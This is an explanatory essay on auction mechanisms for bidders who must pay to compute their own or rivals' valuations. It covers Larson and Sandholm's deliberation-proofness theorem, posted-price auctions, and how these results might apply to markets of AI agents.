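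If the seller announces bidder 1's answer and bidder 2 believes it, bidder 2 stays out after a "yes" and computes its own valuation after a "no". When bidder 1's valuation is 4, the honest answer is "no", so bidder 2 computes. Half the time bidder 2 finds a valuation of 20 and outbids bidder 1, and half the time it bids 2 and bidder 1 gains 2, so bidder 1 gains 1 on average by being honest. If bidder 1 falsely answers "yes", bidder 2 stays out and bidder 1 wins without paying, for a gain of 4, so the mechanism is misleading.

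The general proof applies the same reasoning stage by stage. Larson and Sandholm call feedback "separating" if bidder 2 can always tell from it whether its own computing is worthwhile, and "pooling" otherwise. After pooling feedback, bidder 2 either examines bidder 1's problem or waits for the next stage. Separating feedback gives a weak bidder 1 a reason to pretend to be strong. An auction that reveals the information too late, as the English auction did, is no better than one that never reveals it.

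But a bidder 2 who understands the game would expect the bluff. If bidder 1 always answered "yes" when weak, the answer would carry no information, and bidder 2 would go back to examining bidder 1's problem. So the deception would probably not last, and strategic deliberation is the more likely result.

Real bidders seem to benefit when rivals think they are strong. Pernoud and Gleyze (2024), in *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions*, discuss the American spectrum auction of 1994, in which telephone companies bid for regional licences. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per resident, even though the less profitable Chicago licence sold for $31. Pernoud and Gleyze suggest that Pacific Telesis, the main telephone company in California, may have scared off competitors. Pacific Telesis really was strong, but its case shows how much a bidder could gain from a successful bluff.

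### How far the theorem reaches

Because the theorem requires a mechanism to work "for every possible set of deliberative agents", Larson and Sandholm can refute a mechanism by finding one set for which it fails. The same mechanism may work well for many others. A Vickrey auction for a single item, for instance, is deliberation-proof when computing is free until a deadline. The theorem doesn't measure how often failures occur or how serious they are.

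The proof depends on further assumptions about payments and who gets the item. The 2005 version assumes that an agent pays nothing if it reports having done no work on its own problem. In 2004, Larson and Sandholm assumed instead that a bidder who has not computed reports a valuation of zero, and that its rival then pays no more than it would against a higher report. This makes the bluff profitable, since bidder 1 gets the item cheaply once bidder 2 has withdrawn.

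The assumption about who gets the item is more restrictive. Bidder 1 must win for certain when strong, and must still win when both bidders are weak. Larson and Sandholm mention a lottery in which higher bids bring better odds as an example of a strategy-dependent mechanism, but nobody wins such a lottery for certain, so the construction as written does not cover it. It also does not cover a seller who offers the item to one bidder after another at a fixed price, because a bidder who values the item at less than the price would lose money by pretending to be strong. The theorem as worded is therefore broader than the proof establishes.

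Later work supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. *Informationally Simple Incentives* (Gleyze and Pernoud, 2023) studies mechanisms whose agents can pay to learn about their own and others' preferences. It finds that, outside special cases, agents have no incentive to learn about each other only if the mechanism meets a separability condition that most mechanisms of economic interest fail. This confirms that the problem is widespread, though not universal, and does not depend on the two-bidder example that Larson and Sandholm constructed.

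Larson and Sandholm suspected that strategic deliberation arises mainly when agents differ in how easily they can deliberate, and they suggested looking for mechanisms that are deliberation-proof when those differences are small. Pernoud and Gleyze's model of a Vickrey auction gives reason to doubt that small differences would be enough. All buyers in the model are alike at the start, and each can choose how precisely to learn its own valuation and the highest valuation among its rivals, yet in equilibrium buyers still study their rivals first.

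They illustrate this with a buyer and one rival, each with ten equally likely valuations, and a cost of learning proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Learning its own valuation exactly costs the buyer about 2.30 units. It can instead find out whether each valuation is in the upper or lower half, then learn its own exactly only if both are in the same half. This costs about 2.19 units on average and is just as good for bidding, because if the valuations are in different halves, the buyer already knows whether it should win. The saving is only 5%, but it doesn't require any difference between the bidders.

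Pernoud and Gleyze also cite an account of how the telephone company GTE prepared for the 1994 spectrum auction. GTE's team checked which rivals could bid for each licence, estimated their budgets and looked at how each licence would fit GTE's existing networks. It then concentrated on the licences GTE had a reasonable chance of winning. This is a single anecdote, but it comes closer to showing strategic deliberation by a real bidder than anything in Larson and Sandholm's evidence.

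### Efficient incentives to deliberate

In *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) reached a much more favourable result for the same family of auctions. Agents in their model can secretly pay for information before they take part. With private values, the generalized Vickrey auction gives agents efficient incentives to acquire information and then allocates the items efficiently given what they have learned. With common values, where one agent's information affects what an item is worth to others, no mechanism can in general achieve both kinds of efficiency.

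The private-value result follows from the payment rule. A winner pays what its presence costs the others, so its gain equals what it adds to total welfare. If learning its valuation gains a bidder 1 after costs, total welfare also rises by 1. Bad equilibria are still possible. In the 10-and-9 auction with a charge of 2, there is one in which only the weaker bidder computes, and total welfare is 7 instead of 8.

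The two results are compatible. As Pernoud and Gleyze point out, Bergemann and Välimäki let agents learn about only one quantity, so a bidder that studies its own valuation cannot also study a rival's. The results also concern different goals, since a mechanism can have efficient incentives without being deliberation-proof.

In the example with valuations of 30 or 4 and 20 or 2, total welfare including the seller averages 17 if bidder 2 stays out. If bidder 2 can work only on its own problem, it does so and raises the total to 18. If it can also examine bidder 1's problem, it does that first and the total rises to 18.5. Preventing strategic deliberation in this auction would reduce total welfare by 0.5, although Larson and Sandholm regard it as a waste of resources.

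Some waste remains because bidder 2 pays 1 to repeat a computation that bidder 1 has already done. If bidder 2 could learn the result for free, the total would be 19.5, so the miscomputing ratio with the seller included is about 1.05. To reach 19.5, bidder 1 would have to reveal its valuation honestly, but when that valuation is 4, bidder 1 gains 3 more by bluffing.

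## Ways around the theorem and rules for AI agents

Larson and Sandholm thought designers could get around the theorem by relaxing one of the three properties. They would not relax the requirement that a mechanism be non-misleading, because it is already weak and they wanted to spare agents strategic work. They were more willing to give up deliberation-proofness. Besides looking for guarantees that hold when agents are similar, they suggested making use of strategic deliberation. An agent that can compute with little effort could act as an expert and solve valuation problems for everyone else in return for payment.

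The two-bidder example shows why this is attractive and why it is difficult. As before, bidder 1 values the item at 30 or 4, and bidder 2 values it at 20 or 2. Bidder 2 pays 3 to solve its own problem or 1 to solve bidder 1's, while bidder 1's computing is nearly free. If bidder 1 solved both problems, the item could always go to whoever valued it more, and total welfare would average 21 instead of the 19.5 possible when each bidder solves its own.

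But bidder 1 also wants the item. If it values the item at 30 and finds a plan worth 20 to bidder 2, it can hide the plan and pay 2 instead of 20 in a Vickrey auction. Bidder 1 would need a fee of more than 18 to gain from revealing the plan. Bidder 2 can check a good route plan it is given, but it can't easily check a claim that no good plan exists. An expert who isn't a bidder would be safer.

### An auction that tells bidders when to compute

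Larson and Sandholm also suggested relaxing preference-formation-independence slightly. The mechanism would have some information about the agents' performance profiles and costs, and would use it to guide who computes and when.

Larson's *Reducing costly information acquisition in auctions* (2006) showed that if the designer has some information about how bidders research their valuations, there is an auction in which, in equilibrium, bidders research only their own valuations and report the results truthfully. Thompson and Leyton-Brown call it an "optimal search auction". Bidders have independent valuations and can pay to learn them exactly, even while the auction is running. They can also research their rivals' valuations. Cremer, Spiegel and Zheng had designed a similar auction, in which the seller uses the bids so far to decide which new buyers to ask next, but their bidders could not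 research each other's valuations.

Larson and Sandholm had pointed to the economist Martin Weitzman's theory of search as a basis for such auctions. Weitzman's rule gives each bidder an index $z$, the value of a sure alternative at which paying to learn the bidder's valuation $v$ would only just be worthwhile:

$$E[\max(v - z,\, 0)] = \text{cost of learning } v.$$

For bidder 2 this means $0.5(20 - z) = 3$, so its index is 14. Bidder 1's index is almost 30, because its computing is nearly free. The seller asks bidders to compute in descending order of index and stops once it finds a valuation above every remaining index. Here it asks bidder 1 first, stops if the valuation is 30, and asks bidder 2 if the valuation is 4. Total welfare then averages 19.5.

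The payments also have to stop bidder 1 from bluffing. In this example, charging any winner 4 is enough, though Larson's own payment rule may differ. A weak bidder 1 gains nothing by claiming to be strong, since it would pay 4 for an item worth 4, and a strong one gains nothing by waiting, since the price would not fall. If the seller instead charged 10 for an early win and 4 for a late one, a strong bidder 1 would want to examine bidder 2's problem. If it found that bidder 2 was weak, it could pretend to be weak too and save 6.

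The price of 4 works only because it matches bidder 1's low valuation. If that valuation were 6, a weak bidder 1 would gain 2 by bluffing and only 1 on average by being honest. So the designer needs the information that preference-formation-independence would withhold. Each bidder also has to trust the others to follow the equilibrium.

### Fixed prices, one bidder at a time

Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, looked for auctions in which bidders need no such trust, and found that sequential posted-price auctions qualify. The seller offers the item to one bidder at a time, at a price set in advance for that bidder. The auction ends when a bidder accepts. A bidder that refuses gets no second offer.

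Each bidder then faces an ordinary shopping decision that does not depend on the other bidders. *Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* (Celis, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a used car that may be worth anything from $5,000 to $10,000 to a buyer, with all values equally likely. If an inspection that reveals the value costs $200, the buyer should buy without inspecting at a price below about $6,400, and should neither inspect nor buy above about $8,600. In between, it should pay for the inspection and buy if the car is worth more than the price.

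Thompson and Leyton-Brown prove that every such auction gives bidders a dominant strategy when their valuations are private and independent. They also prove that in some settings no other kind of auction does. This is because research is worth doing only if it can decide whether the bidder wins, so a bidder whom the seller asks to do research must be sure of winning if it finds a high valuation. Two bidders can't both be sure of this for one item, so the seller has to finish with one before turning to the next.

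Their proof assumes that bidders cannot study their rivals. They left the case where bidders can to future work, but the argument seems to extend to it. Suppose the seller offers the item to bidder 1 at 10 and then, if bidder 1 refuses, to bidder 2 at 4. When the offer reaches bidder 2, the item is available and the price is fixed, so knowing bidder 1's valuation would not help it. Bidder 2 pays 3 to solve its own problem, for an even chance of gaining 16. A weak bidder 1 who pretended to be strong would pay 10 for an item worth 4. The auction is strategy-dependent and has all three properties that are incompatible according to the theorem.

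Larson and Sandholm listed posted-price auctions among those their 2004 theorem covers, so this is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Their proof doesn't apply to it because the proof requires an allocation that no sequence of posted prices can produce. In that allocation, a weak bidder 1 wins against a weak rival but loses to a strong one, and so does a strong bidder 2. Whichever bidder gets the first offer wins or loses on its own valuation alone, so its result can't depend on its rival's strength.

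The drawback is that the item sometimes goes unsold. In the example, this happens a quarter of the time, when both bidders are weak. The item is then worth 4 to bidder 1, so the average loss is 1, which happens to equal what bidder 2 saves by not examining its rival. Total welfare is therefore 18.5, the same as in the Vickrey auction with strategic deliberation.

Bidders also need time to compute after receiving an offer. If all computing had to end before the first offer, bidder 2 would not know whether it would get an offer. It would then do best to check bidder 1's valuation first, as in the Vickrey auction.

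### How much revenue does the seller give up?

Celis and colleagues extended the result to bidders with any range of valuations. For a single item, every deterministic auction that gives such bidders dominant strategies is equivalent to a sequence of posted prices. The best sequence therefore earns at least as much as any other auction of that kind, though it may earn less than auctions without dominant strategies.

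In one of their examples, two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and pay 0.01 to learn them. The best sequence offers the item at 0.625 and then at 0.5, and raises about 0.391 on average. A Vickrey auction with a minimum price of 0.5 would raise about 0.417 in equilibrium if neither bidder could study the other. The seller thus gives up about 6% of that revenue to get dominant strategies, but still earns more than the 0.333 that a Vickrey auction without a minimum price would raise.

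With several items, sequences of posted prices are not always the best auctions with dominant strategies, but Celis and colleagues prove that they can come reasonably close. They treat each bidder as an ordinary bidder whose valuation stays within the range of prices at which research is worthwhile. In the car example, a buyer who values the car at $9,500 is treated as valuing it at about $8,600, because it would refuse any higher price without looking. Known results for ordinary bidders then apply. With several identical items, some sequence earns at least $(e-1)/e$, or about 63%, of the most that any auction with dominant strategies could. The guarantee falls to a half or a third under more complicated restrictions on who can win together. These are worst-case figures, and to choose good prices the seller has to know the distribution of valuations and the cost of research, which the bidders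 never report.

### When one bidder's valuation depends on another's

The case for posted prices depends on independent valuations. Suppose a painting is worth 100 if genuine and nothing if forged, and a dealer declines to buy it at 40. If the dealer had it examined, the refusal suggests that it is forged. If the dealer just had no room for it, the odds that it is genuine are unchanged, and it is still a bargain at 40. The next buyer would therefore pay to find out what the dealer knew, so posted prices no longer prevent strategic deliberation.

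Bidders may also choose badly what to research. Brinkman, Wellman and Page (2014), in *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition*, modelled two energy companies bidding for land that may hold oil, gas or both. Each company can test for only one of them, and learns which test its rival chose but not the result. The land is worth 1 with both resources, nothing with neither and $g$ with only one. One would expect the companies to test for different resources, since together they would learn more. But if a test is correct with a probability below

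$$\frac{\sqrt{1-g}}{\sqrt{1-g}+\sqrt{g}},$$

they both test for the same one whenever they test at all in a pure equilibrium. With $g = 0.2$, this happens when tests are right less than two thirds of the time. A company profits only when its own result is good and its rival's is bad, and with unreliable tests of a single resource this happens often enough.

Bergemann, Shi and Valimaki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, found that bidders with interdependent valuations may also acquire more information than is socially optimal in the generalized Vickrey auction.

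### Larson on AI agents

Larson's recent work on AI still concerns rules for groups but has moved away from valuations that take effort to determine. In *Cooperative AI*, the slides for a January 2025 talk, Larson (2025) lists four requirements for cooperation between people and machines: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Institutions are shared beliefs or rules that support the other three, so they include mechanisms. The slides reproduce a figure from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper Larson co-authored. Part of the figure shows AI researchers taking a planner's view and improving the setting in which agents meet, instead of building a better agent for one user.

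The slides also describe limited agents quite unlike those of 2001, which control their own reasoning perfectly. In Larson's work with Sarkar and Czarnecki on self-driving cars, some drivers do not reason about others at all, and some accept any manoeuvre that is safe enough. The car has to plan for a mixture of such drivers. Larson reports that these models matched human driving well compared with alternatives.

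In the 2026 interview with AIhub, Larson asks what happens to existing models and algorithms when agents negotiate with "text and tokens as their action space". Larson hopes to use machine learning to find new institutions that guide learning agents well, but had no concrete results yet. Larson says the risks of systems with many agents include weak ways of reasoning about trust and commitment, and small misunderstandings of other agents' intentions that lead to very bad outcomes.

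The interview also covers "deliberation", but there the word means discussion. Larson's group has explored whether agents can reach a good result with a simple voting rule if they first talk in a well-structured way. Neither the slides nor the interview deals with agents who spend resources to compute their valuations. Applying the auction results to today's AI agents is therefore an inference from the older papers, not a position Larson takes in either source.

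### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

The assumption of shared algorithms is probably more realistic now than in 2001. Two companies that use the same commercial language model already share much of their algorithm, and either can run the model on what it thinks is the other's problem. Their instructions, tools and private data may still differ, and the same model can give different answers on different runs.

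Costs are partly public as well. Suppliers usually publish a price per token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. A rival can look up this price, but it can't see how many tokens a company will use on a problem, or whether the company has a discount or its own hardware.

Access to the rival's problem is much more doubtful. To work out what a delivery job is worth to a competitor, an agent needs to know the competitor's orders and depots, which the competitor has good reason to keep secret. The assumption is more plausible where the relevant facts are public, as with the networks of telephone companies bidding for spectrum. An agent acting for a consumer may also be hard to study because much of its problem depends on the consumer's tastes.

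The assumption of optimal control is also hard to defend. An agent may keep reasoning after it has stopped making progress, or ignore its rivals when studying them would be worthwhile. A researcher could test the assumption with the two-bidder example by giving a language-model agent both valuation problems, charging it 1 for looking at its rival's, and varying the charge for solving its own. An optimal agent would switch plans at charges of 2 and 6, the limits derived earlier for bidder 2. If real agents switched at very different points, a designer would do better to study their behaviour than to calculate a deliberation equilibrium.

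### Does cheaper computing solve the problem?

Lower computing costs shrink the problem but don't eliminate it. If both of bidder 2's costs in the Vickrey auction are multiplied by $s$, solving its own problem first is worth $4 - 3s$ and examining its rival first is worth $4 - 2.5s$. Examining its rival first is therefore better by $0.5s$, as long as the costs are above zero. But if costs fall by 99%, the advantage is only 0.005, which is too small to matter much.

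Cheaper computing can even create strategic deliberation. If bidder 2 had to pay 8 to solve its own problem and 1 to solve its rival's, it would stay out of the auction. If both costs halved, solving its rival's problem first would be worth 1.5 and solving its own first would be worth nothing, so it would enter and start with its rival's.

The effect also depends on which costs fall. Suppose bidder 2 pays 1 to examine its rival's problem: 0.8 for the rival's data and 0.2 for computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, bidder 2 pays 0.3 to solve its own problem but still pays 0.82 to examine its rival's, so it no longer has a reason to do so. Cheaper computing therefore helps most where rivals' data is expensive to get.

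Bidders may also use the savings to work on harder problems. If planning routes costs a delivery company a tenth as much, the company may start planning for ten times as many scenarios, and its total cost per auction would stay the same. A lower cost per step also does not remove a deadline, which still matters to a bidder with several items to value.

### Choosing the rules

For someone setting up a market for AI agents, these results bear on four choices.

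A platform that runs the agents could charge for every computing step, but a uniform charge has the same effect as raising $s$. In the example, it gives bidder 2 more reason to work on its rival's problem first, until costs have risen by 60%, when bidder 2 leaves. A surcharge of just over 0.5 on work on the rival's problem would stop bidder 2 from doing this without driving it away. But the platform would have to recognise such work, and companies could do it elsewhere.

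If bidders in a single-item Vickrey auction can compute for free until a deadline, they have no incentive to study their rivals, but they may still duplicate each other's work. Posted prices avoid this duplication, but each bidder needs time to compute after receiving an offer. If ten delivery companies received offers in turn and each needed a weekend to plan its routes, the process could take ten weekends. Agents that plan in minutes would make posted prices much more practical.

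A bidder facing a posted price needs to know only the price and that its turn has come, provided valuations are independent. If they are interdependent, announcing that an earlier bidder refused may deter a buyer who would have valued the item, while hiding the refusal gives the buyer a reason to investigate.

The order of offers affects total welfare. If the seller in the example kept the same prices but approached bidder 2 first, welfare would fall from 18.5 to 14.5, because bidder 2 would always pay to compute and would sometimes take an item worth 30 to bidder 1. Finding a good order requires some knowledge of valuations and costs. If the seller asks the bidders for this information, they may misreport it to get an earlier offer or a lower price.
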